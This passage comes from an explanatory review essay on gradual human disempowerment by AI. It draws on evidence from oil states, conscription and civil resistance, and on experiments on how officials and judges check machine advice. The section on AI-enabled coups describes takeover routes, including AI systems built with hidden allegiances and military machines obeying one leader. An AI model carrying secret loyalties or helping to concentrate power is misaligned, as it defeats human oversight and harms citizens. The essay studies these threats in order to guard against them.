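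Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union traditionally protects workers, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate, so neither will necessarily follow the American path. Fear of advanced AI might change policy before such AI exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in social life caused by anticipating a technological threshold rather than crossing it.

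This objection is strong against any claim that the drift will be smooth or uniform, but weaker as a reason to expect people to win. Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a state suppressing unrest may entrench the existing order for decades, and that disempowerment could proceed for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The precedents also come from states that needed workers and soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the security apparatus, resistance has the best chance early on, while soldiers can still refuse to suppress it.

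### Who loses control?

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live comfortably, even better than before. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect their basic interests, and in the extreme case they die out. Jedlička notes that the paper compares people in this condition to "cattle in an industrial farm".

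*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that relative disempowerment need not be bad, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. If AI really did serve their interests better, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. This is a fair objection to counting every delegated decision as a loss. But someone has to be able to tell whether the AI still serves people's interests, and to take the decisions back if it doesn't.

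The essay accepts most of the argument about the state, but concludes that the result is "gradual power concentration", in which citizens lose influence because the state no longer needs them, while presidents, officials and company heads keep theirs. The people who control the leading states and AI companies number in the dozens, have strong reasons to avoid losing power, and could ask a truthful AI where events were heading. The author guesses that if developers have solved alignment, so that AI does what its users intend, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

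Kulveit answered that formal power may stop being real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the 13th century. The king once had a say in the taxes and could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he no longer decides what happens to the money. Kulveit also thinks that people at the top of large institutions often serve the institution more than they direct it.

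Another commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I of England fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and Louis XVI of France was beheaded too. Later British kings gave up power peacefully because they had seen what happened to kings who resisted. The commenter thought the AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others, which is the scenario that gradual disempowerment was supposed to replace.

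The royal example shows that a ruler can keep formal authority for centuries after losing effective authority. But the power went to other people, who wanted it and in several cases fought for it, so the example is not a precedent for power that passes to no one.

Kulveit's better argument is about whom the government's AI would obey. If it obeys one person, such as the president, a republic becomes a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to resist. If it serves the state in general, no human directs it, and officials "will just rubber-stamp" what it proposes. The essay's author asked why the people in office would not foresee this and change the AI's goals. One possible answer is that each office might block the others, because checks and balances exist to stop any one person from redirecting the state.

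Another of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly give up control, accepting a bargain in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over. If some leaders accepted, their rivals would face pressure to do the same. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to make the best case for the argument, in which hundreds of officials and executives distrust each other, adopt ideologies that deny any loss and prefer AI that flatters them. Its author found this more convincing than expected, but still unlikely.

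In either outcome, the state no longer answers to most citizens, but the dispute still matters a great deal for choosing a remedy. Limits on a president's power over government AI would help against a dictatorship but might leave nobody able to redirect a system that serves only the institution.

### What would count against the hypothesis

Gradual disempowerment is hard to test for because its early stages look like success. If officials are happy with their AI advisers and services are improving, a proponent can still say the decline will come later. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that losses of human control may be too subtle to detect until people have already ceded their authority, and calls for a formal framework that clearly defines disempowerment.

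In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, whether deference disempowers someone depends on its effects, such as whether it distorts their view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. A minister who follows good advice and understands the reasons has not lost anything important, so counting the decisions that people hand to machines would not be enough to show disempowerment.

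A testable version would compare how far a state needs its people with how well it responds to them. If voting rights stay the same while the need falls, the hypothesis predicts that the state will become less responsive. Several observations would count against it:

- A state draws little of its revenue from human work and has largely automated its police and army, yet for decades it keeps funding good services, obeying its courts and changing leaders after elections. This would undermine the claim that implicit control matters much.
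- Governments that insist on real human vetoes keep up with rivals that have dropped them. This would undermine the claim that competition forces states to automate.
- Legislatures repeatedly withdraw automated systems after public protest, even when doing so is expensive, and remain able to do so as the systems become more capable. This would suggest that the drift is reversible.
- A small group still directs a highly automated state generations later, and can change its aims at will. This would count against the disempowerment of all humans, but it would confirm the fear of power concentration.

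None of these states exists yet, but researchers can test part of the hypothesis against historical cases. Rulers have sometimes stopped needing a group's taxes or military service while the group's legal rights stayed the same. If such groups usually kept their influence, history would already cast doubt on the argument from implicit control.

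## History: what happened when rulers needed fewer people

Merchants in Kuwait and Qatar helped pay for their governments until oil money arrived. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) cites the political scientist Jill Crystal, who found that the discovery of oil made both governments less accountable to these merchants. Laurie Brand described the opposite change in Jordan, arguing that pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s after foreign aid and money sent home by Jordanians abroad had fallen.

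Both cases fit the argument that states serve people because they need them. But a few cases picked by specialists could fit by chance, so researchers have also compared many countries. They have studied states that needed less tax from their people, states that needed fewer soldiers, and governments whose soldiers refused to obey.

### Oil money and democracy

A rentier state gets much of its income from foreigners, for example by selling them oil, so it has less need to tax its own people. Oil is a reasonable stand-in for AI wealth because a few workers can produce a lot of it and the money can go straight to the government.

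Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 (least democratic) to 10 (most democratic). The model took account of the year, the state's score five years earlier, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The part of the result that matters here is

score = … − 0.035 × oil + 0.92 × ln(income),

where "oil" is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP and "income" is income per head, both measured five years earlier. Kuwait and Nigeria exported fuel worth about 45% of GDP, which takes about 1.5 points off the predicted score. If the oil also doubled income per head, the income term would give back about 0.6. Oil did more damage in poor countries than in rich ones, and Ross noted that large discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

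Two other results help test whether it matters that rulers need people. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people than oil for the same export value, did not lower the democracy score. States that relied more on taxing people and companies were also more democratic a year later, but this link faded within two or three years, and adding taxes to the model shrank the oil effect by only 17%. The need for taxes may explain part of oil's effect, but probably not most of it.

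Countries with oil also differ from other countries in ways that are hard to measure. The history that gave the Gulf its monarchies, for example, might have kept the region undemocratic even without oil. One remedy, called country fixed effects, is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Haber and Menaldo (2011) did this with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil holds back democracy. Ross had already reported in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant with fixed effects.

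Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil's effect on democracy depends on the period. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil, and oil had no clear effect on democracy there. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. After 1980, countries without much oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. The effect in this later period remained when the analysis included fixed effects. Lall reached the same conclusion using a better method for handling missing data.

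This reply supports the argument from implicit control. Oil seems to have started to matter when governments began to receive the money from it, which let them depend less on their citizens.

Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, still doubt that there is a general pattern. They think the harm is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Latin America's oil producers became democracies, and Smith and Waldner suggest oil money may even have helped some new democracies last. Ross's own figures partly support them, since separating out the Arabian Peninsula cut the estimated effect of oil by about 60%, though it remained significant. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, think researchers may be further from agreement than a decade earlier.

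Brazil offers a cleaner test, because a formula sets how much each municipality receives in offshore oil royalties. The formula uses the municipality's location and population and the price of oil, none of which the mayor controls. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, followed 939 municipalities through four elections. A typical increase in royalties (one standard deviation) raised the sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 6.5 percentage points where local institutions were weak, but had no detectable effect where they were strong. Mayors in municipalities with weak institutions hired more staff and spent more on their campaigns.

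Bhavnani and colleagues measured the strength of a town's institutions by how much tax it collected before the boom. That measure also reflects how much the mayor depended on residents' money, so the result could be partly due to that dependence. A check that counted the local councils overseeing schools, security and planning gave a similar result, which suggests that oversight matters in its own right. A democracy with strong courts and auditors may therefore be safer than the experience of the Gulf states suggests.

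None of these studies includes a state that needs almost no human labour. Ross's equation for oil predicts a loss of 3.5 points out of ten if fuel exports equal 100% of GDP, but in the mid-1990s they equalled only 48% in Brunei, the most oil-reliant state on Ross's list. Oil states also still need people to guard the wells, staff the ministries and police the streets. The effect might level off beyond the range of the data, or it might suddenly grow once a government no longer needs police either. Comparisons between countries cannot settle which would happen. Andersen and Ross warn that an effect found in one era may not hold in another, citing one that appeared within about a decade.

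### Soldiers and the vote

In his influential *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers had to bargain for the money and men they needed for war because people resisted handing them over. Rights and representation were among the things rulers gave in return.

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, tested this idea for conscription. They looked at countries where some men still could not vote, which gave them 1,371 country-years from the early 19th century onwards and 47 occasions when a government extended the vote to more men. Their model, which allowed for income, urbanisation, inequality and reliance on oil or minerals, gives the chance of an extension in a given year:

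| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Conscripts seem to have gained the vote when the state was asking them to risk their lives. Conscription had no such effect on votes for women, who were not conscripted, so a general wave of reform is a less likely explanation. Germany conscripted men and gave all men the vote on unification in 1871, just after a war with France. Britain had no conscription until the First World War, and gave all men the vote only towards the end of it.

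With only 47 extensions, the exact percentages are uncertain. The vote also gave people only limited power. Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and becoming a democracy, which also requires free elections and a government that answers to voters or parliament. German men, for example, could vote for a parliament after 1871, but the chancellor still answered to the emperor.

Rulers may also have extended the vote out of fear. *Workers of the World, Unite!* studies Europe between 1820 and 1938 and uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened a government felt. It finds strong evidence that fear of revolution led to wider voting rights, and some evidence that war did too. A government can fear people whose work it does not need, so fear would still give citizens some influence after automation, as long as they could threaten the government.

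A forum essay, *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, applies similar reasoning to weapons. Armoured horsemen were expensive, and aristocracies could supply them more easily than democracies. Guns then gave the advantage to whoever could raise the most men, and democracy spread. The essay warns that drones and robots may reverse this, because a state's ability to produce weapons may no longer depend on its popularity.

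One commenter objected that archers, pikemen and guns had successfully challenged cavalry by about 1500, but democracy had not followed. Another thought that rulers share power when they depend on a large class of skilled fighters who are rich and organised enough to make demands, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, rather than on untrained peasants, who are easy to replace. A third noted that Athens also depended on its warships, whose skilled rowers came mostly from the middle and lower classes.

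Railways may explain much of the delay. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, a very large army would quickly eat all the food within reach and starve. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when a state first made major use of railways in war, and countries with more track raised larger armies. The French Revolution, which many historians credit with creating the mass army, had no clear effect across the 13 countries. If mass armies helped to bring votes for all men, they could hardly have done so in 1500, when such large armies were so hard to feed. But railways can only be part of the explanation, since some countries, including the United States, had given all men the vote on paper before they had mass armies that relied on railways.

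The same study also found that from about 1970, as precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful, great powers with cruise missiles put a smaller share of their people in uniform, by more than one percentage point. This finding is less certain than the one about railways, and it disappears if the two world wars are left out. But *Explaining the worldwide decline in the length of mandatory military service, 1970–2010* confirms that compulsory service has declined considerably since 1970.

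Many more countries became democracies in these decades, even though armies needed fewer people. The United States gave 18-year-olds the vote in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and did not take it back after ending the draft two years later. This is good evidence that rights can outlast the military need that helped to create them. But the people who kept the vote still worked and paid taxes, so governments had lost only one of their reasons to listen to them.

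### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers' reluctance to attack civilians can protect even citizens who never serve in the army. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, examines 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Campaigns did much better when soldiers or police changed sides, which was more likely when the campaign was large and nonviolent. Soldiers are reluctant to fire on a crowd that may include their friends and relatives.

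In the Philippines in 1986, senior officers turned against President Ferdinand Marcos, and crowds came out to protect them. Troops refused to attack the crowds, and Marcos fled. In Burma two years later, the army stayed loyal to the military regime and crushed the protests against it.

Soldiers may also defect because they see that the government is about to fall. When they do, their defection is partly a result of the campaign's success, and comparing campaigns with and without defections will exaggerate how much difference defection makes. Even so, a president cannot stop a crowd by force if the troops refuse to act.

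Who the soldiers are can also matter. French conscripts refused to join an attempt to overthrow President Charles de Gaulle in the early 1960s, but conscripts helped carry out Chile's coup in 1973. Ingesson and colleagues found that conscription did not make coups against democracies any rarer, although many people had expected conscripts, as ordinary citizens, to refuse to take part. Conscription may still affect what happens after a coup. *Institutional Arsenals for Democracy?* covers more than 170 successful coups between 1950 and 2009, and finds that they were over twice as likely to lead to democracy when the military included conscripts.

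Rulers have long tried to avoid relying on people who might sympathise with a crowd. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* mentions the old practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they control, and suggests that autonomous weapons would let rulers avoid such sympathy on a much larger scale.

Machines already do some police work in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. Local governments bought more of it after unrest. To test whether it worked, the economists used the weather, because people are more likely to protest on good days. Good weather led to less unrest in places that had already bought more facial recognition than in places that had bought less. The companies that won the contracts also later developed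 more new software, including products for private customers.

This is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities with and without cameras, since nobody chooses the weather. It suggests that machines can take over part of police work, namely watching and identifying people. If people stay at home because they expect the cameras to recognise them, no officer has to decide whether to fire. But the government still depends on officers to make arrests. The records of unrest come from news reports, which can miss small protests.

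### A coup with hardly any people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, considers what would happen if rulers no longer depended on other people. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, but the plotters also needed the rest of the army not to intervene. A leader whose machines obeyed nobody else would not have to win anyone over, and after the coup could replace even the people who had helped.

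Forethought describes three ways in which this could come about:

- **Open loyalty.** During a crisis, a government might buy robot soldiers trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots might then carry out an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company might have its systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which might eventually run military equipment.
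- **Exclusive access.** A few people might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into the army's own machines.

If the machines do obey, one person can overrule all of them, which is the most extreme concentration of power. That person may be the president whose authority Thompson and Smith want AI companies to accept.

The scenario depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design and hacking. The first two routes also require governments to put such AI in charge of important work, which they can refuse to do. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI follow the law, but fears that rivalry between states will rush the decision.

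In the discussion of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a commenter objected that robots are no better than people at making a government legitimate. Winning a war or dispersing a crowd is often easier than ruling a hostile population, and a modern economy produces little for a ruler people refuse to work with. The commenter doubted that any practical number of robots could protect a mine from the people living around it, unless the ruler was willing to kill or expel them all. Protesters can force a government into that kind of struggle on its own territory, and the commenter guessed that governments lose these struggles 5 to 20% of the time.

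The essay's defenders replied that a ruler with robots to work the mine and build more robots needs much less from the population. Another participant thought the disagreement depended on whether the ruler would be willing to kill on that scale, which seems right. The objection is strong while an economy runs on human work, because killing or expelling the workers destroys what the ruler wanted. It is weaker in a fully automated economy, where sabotage might be the only leverage people had left. Human soldiers have sometimes refused to carry out massacres, but a machine built to obey would not refuse.

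Another objection is that extreme centralisation tends to undermine itself. Rulers who suppress dissent hear only flattery and lose the expertise they need. They also have to delegate, which gives power to subordinates with their own aims, and every ruler eventually dies. The commenter who raised this objection thought AI might delay such failures but was more likely to speed them up. Obedient AI would make delegation safer for a ruler, but it would not settle who inherits the machines. Forethought thinks a ruler's AI might keep pursuing the ruler's goals far into the future. The commenter accepted that even short-lived dictatorships killed enormous numbers of people in the 20th century.

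Forethought's proposed remedies would make leaders depend on other people again. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, require it to obey the law, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Outside experts would check systems for secret loyalties. These safeguards need to be in force before the army depends on AI, because a leader who already commands that AI could remove many of them.

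## Experiments on people who check machine advice

People have to notice that a machine's decision is bad before they can refuse to carry it out for that reason. Experiments can measure how often they notice. If researchers choose at random who sees the machine's advice, they can also measure whether the advice caused people's mistakes.

The public administration scholars Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three such experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and selective adherence (following advice when it fits a stereotype). Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others.

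The first experiment found no evidence of automation bias. The second replicated that result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment tested Dutch civil servants and found neither effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

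The experiments supported selective adherence in one of two tests and automation bias in none of three. But they measured whether people trust a machine more than a person who gives the same advice. A caseworker who approves everything, whether a person or a machine drafted it, would show no automation bias on that measure. The busy superior in Aghion and Tirole's model behaves this way, so the results are not evidence against rubber-stamping.

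### Risk scores change more than predictions

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be rearrested if a court released them. Each worker read 25 short profiles of real defendants and earned more for accurate predictions. Some also saw a risk score about as accurate as those used in American courts.

The workers who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, so on balance their departures from it made the predictions less accurate. A high override rate would therefore not have been evidence of good oversight. The more confident workers tended to do worse, and their opinions of the score's accuracy were unrelated to its actual accuracy.

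To measure how far the score moved people, Green and Chen calculated its influence on the predictions about each defendant:

I = (t − c) / (r − c).

Here c is the average prediction of people who did not see the score, t is the average of those who did, and r is the score. If people guess 40% without the score, the score is 60%, and people who see it guess 50%, then I is 0.5, because the score moved them halfway. Scores that were higher than people's own guesses moved them 25.9% more when the defendant was Black. This resembles selective adherence, though the country and task were different.

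An official might accept a machine's risk prediction but still decide independently how much risk is too much. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested whether people keep those two judgements separate. Its 2,140 participants, all laypeople, considered either defendants awaiting trial or applicants for government home improvement loans. Some participants made the decisions and others only estimated the risks, because asking the deciders for an estimate would have drawn their attention to risk. In both groups, some participants saw a risk score and some did not.

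In the loans task, the score made people's estimates of default risk more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Yet rejections stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it), because people who saw the score became more cautious. When they thought an applicant had a 30% risk of default, they rejected the application about 19% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not seen a score. Green and Chen estimate that this caution reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the bail task, the score made people more lenient towards defendants they thought low-risk and harsher towards those they thought high-risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by an estimated 1.9%.

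If officials react in the same way, a ministry could tighten its lending policy by buying a risk score, without anyone debating the change. The evidence is indirect, since Green and Chen inferred the deciders' beliefs from other participants' estimates. They also cite an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in a simulation. Seeing a risk score made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one, but the experiment could not show whether they had changed their view of the risk or the weight they gave it.

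### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Unlike a risk score, a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can defend its answer in fluent prose. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested how such advice affects 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps. The caseworkers do not decide claims, but they have to apply the same complicated rules as the officials who do.

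Each caseworker answered 45 deliberately hard multiple-choice questions based on common errors in real cases, without looking anything up. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question. Gosciak and colleagues prepared right and wrong suggestions in advance so they could set how accurate each person's chatbot was.

| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of caseworkers |
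|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped a little, because it was right more often than caseworkers working alone. But the caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and how accurate they thought it was was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and the chatbot's quality did not significantly affect how often they agreed with it.

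Gosciak and colleagues then looked at 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot got 38% of these right. A right suggestion raised that to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Many caseworkers evidently gave up a right answer they would have reached on their own. But only four of the 35 questions were easy, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

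These figures give a rough idea of how good a chatbot has to be. If a right suggestion raises accuracy by g and a wrong one lowers it by l, the chatbot helps on balance when the share of its suggestions that are right is greater than

l / (g + l).

Across all 35 questions, the chatbot would have to be right about a third of the time, or 18 / (35 + 18), to help as much as it harms. On the easy questions, caseworkers working alone were right at least 75% of the time, so a right suggestion could add at most 25 points, while a wrong one took away about 50. The chatbot would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time on those questions. An agency that introduces a chatbot for difficult questions may therefore do harm if its staff start using it for simple ones.

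Caseworkers also rejected good advice. With a chatbot that was always right, they scored 65% on the hard questions, though they could have scored 100% by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Being unable to tell when the machine is wrong may lead some reviewers to reject its advice too often and others to follow it too often.

### Law students with the case file

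Reviewers did better when they could check the advice against documents. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built an assistant for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Companies that buy unpaid debts sue the debtors there, and most debtors never respond. The company can then request a default judgment, a ruling in its favour because the debtor offered no defence. Court staff are supposed to check more than a dozen legal requirements first, such as whether the debt is too old, and they have about four minutes per case.

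Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Some students had an assistant that uses a language model to recommend whether the papers in a case satisfy each requirement, and others worked without it. The assistant quotes the passages that support its answer, and the reviewer can open the original page to check them.

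Students with the assistant judged 5.3 percentage points more of the requirements correctly and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that students without it had judged correctly. On six of the seven requirements studied, they were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, the reverse of the result for bail predictions, but these differences were not statistically significant.

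The evidence on serious errors is thinner. Only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. Students working alone caught 73% of these and students with the assistant caught 82%, a difference of one case. The results are much stronger for finding a date or an amount in a long file, where the assistant's quotations let students confirm an answer faster than they could have found it themselves.

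### Judges in working courts

In a much larger trial in Pakistan, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with the judiciary to randomly assign 1,559 trial judges to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot grounded in Pakistani case law and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

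Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of the judges' writing improved or stayed the same.

This is the best evidence so far that officials can use a language model in their real work without an obvious loss of quality. But a wrong ruling leads to an appeal only if the losing side recognises the mistake and can afford to challenge it. The judges also chose when to consult JudgeGPT, and used it mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting. The caseworker who receives a drafted refusal for every claim is in a weaker position, because they see the machine's proposed outcome before thinking about the case.

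### Why reviewers miss errors

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have too much else to attend to. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on machine advice. But none of the three language-model trials compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. Worledge and colleagues think a shorter time limit might have made their assistant more useful for catching defects, because students working without the assistant could not have read the whole file.

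A reviewer also needs independent information to check the advice against. The Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules and could not judge the chatbot, while the law students had the full case file and caught most of the assistant's errors. These results fit that explanation but do not prove it, because the two trials also differed in participants, tasks and kinds of error. A proper test would give two groups of caseworkers the same suggestions and let only one group consult the policy manual.

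Uneven blame could lead a reviewer to approve a draft they suspect is wrong. Suppose that a caseworker believes a draft is wrong with probability w. They expect an amount of blame F if they follow a wrong draft, and D if they depart from a right one. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame will depart from the draft only if

w > D / (D + F).

If wrongly departing from the machine's draft brings as much blame as wrongly accepting it, a caseworker who wants to avoid blame has reason to depart whenever the draft seems more likely wrong than right. If wrongly departing brings four times as much blame, the caseworker needs to be more than 80% sure that the draft is wrong. An agency can create this imbalance by asking staff for written reasons every time they depart from a draft but not when they accept one.

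The online workers, law students and nonprofit caseworkers faced no such imbalance in blame, so their results cannot show how much it matters. The nearest evidence is older research, cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues, in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. That supports holding reviewers responsible both for following bad advice and for rejecting good advice, but it does not show what happens when reviewers are blamed only for rejecting advice.

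Loss of skill is the hardest mechanism to test. People who stop deciding cases may gradually lose the ability to decide them, but a session lasting a few hours is too short to show this. Researchers would have to follow reviewers for months or years and then ask them to work without the machine. Experience may not offer much protection anyway, since Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' years of experience were only weakly related to their scores. If skill does fade, a ministry could keep all its caseworkers and still find, after switching the system off, that few of them could do the job.

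### Explanations, training and deciding first

Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which a machine's explanation of its reasoning made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A language model's explanation also may not reflect how it reached its answer. Pointing people to evidence they can check looks more promising. In an experiment with 206 law students, also cited by Worledge and colleagues, highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve the work. Worledge and colleagues' own trial cannot show how much the quotations helped, because no group used the assistant without them.

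Another approach is to vary the explanation from case to case. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analysis written by a language model on people predicting incomes and reoffending. Participants who received an adaptive version almost always had the lowest rates of accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. The experiment also measured how often people who saw no advice gave the same wrong answers as the machine. This check is useful because a reviewer who approves a wrong draft may have made the same mistake independently.

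In Pakistan, judges trained on JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those who had only the general course. They also shifted away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to detect, towards tasks such as improving or summarising text. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that training can keep officials away from risky uses than that it helps them spot errors. The law students' trial cannot show whether training helps people spot errors either, because both groups received the same training.

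Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the machine's is an example of "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. *To Trust or to Think*, an experiment that Green cites, found that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI. But if caseworkers must decide every claim before seeing the draft, the system saves them little time. As a compromise, an agency could require this only for a random sample of claims, which would also show how often the caseworker and the system disagree.

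### From a short task to a full caseload

A short experiment can show that advice causes people to make mistakes, or that one design leads to fewer mistakes than another, but it is a poor guide to how many of a system's mistakes an office will miss. In the food stamp experiment, some caseworkers saw 21 wrong suggestions out of 45. An official whose system is wrong once in 500 cases may go for weeks without seeing an error, and may stop looking for them.

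How often people see advice may also affect how strongly they respond to it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who responds more to an algorithm's recommendations when a larger share of cases come with one. If real judges behave this way, an experiment that provides advice in half of the cases will underestimate the influence of advice in a court that provides it in every case.

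Officials also have colleagues to consult and may know the people involved, which could help them catch errors that a participant in an experiment would miss. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues observe that little is known about how officials use such scores in their daily work.

Experiments can also make human review look better than it is. Worledge and colleagues examined 92 requests for default judgment that the Los Angeles court had handled without their assistant. The court rejected none of the six requests with defects that should have blocked the judgment. Inexperienced students working without AI caught most such defects, but they had a checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff had about four minutes.

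## Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Many judges in American criminal courts see a risk score before they decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, or whether a convicted person goes to prison. Unlike the Los Angeles staff, who let defective requests through, these judges often don't follow the score. Researchers have measured how often they depart from it and, with more difficulty, whether the results improve when they do.

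### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop, is one of the best-known scores for use before trial. It uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Race and gender are not among the inputs. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on such tools, its weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each fact changes the odds of an outcome. The developers rounded the weights to whole numbers, so that anyone can calculate a score by adding up points:

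points = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉.

Each x records a fact about the defendant, and each w is the number of points assigned to that fact. The points become a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another from 1 to 6 for new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violence. A second formula, the Decision-Making Framework, combines the scores with local policy and resources to recommend release or cash bail, which is money a defendant must deposit with the court to go free. A county that adopts the framework therefore decides in advance how much risk justifies cash bail. Bovens and Zouridis found this kind of choice moving from officials to system designers.

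American courts use COMPAS in sentencing as well as bail. Its maker, Equivant, discloses little about how the tool works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. Machine learning is rare in this field, and the only example Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found was a system for Pennsylvania's parole board.

These tools predict moderately well. A common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen defendant who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who did not. Guessing would achieve 0.5. A review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values between 0.64 and 0.73, so even the best result put more than a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order.

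The information judges see varies from place to place. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a large mid-Atlantic city that developed its own tool. Its bail judges receive a report with two scores, a recommendation, the charges and personal details such as the defendant's address and race. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and lasts less than five minutes. The prosecutor almost never attends.

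### How often judges depart from the score

Judges in that city overrode 18% of the recommendations in 37,855 cases. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from 2017 to 2019 provides a better measure of the score's influence, because the court commissioners who decide bail there saw the PSA in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The first published analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* by Kosuke Imai and co-authors (2020), describes the trial as the first field experiment of its kind.

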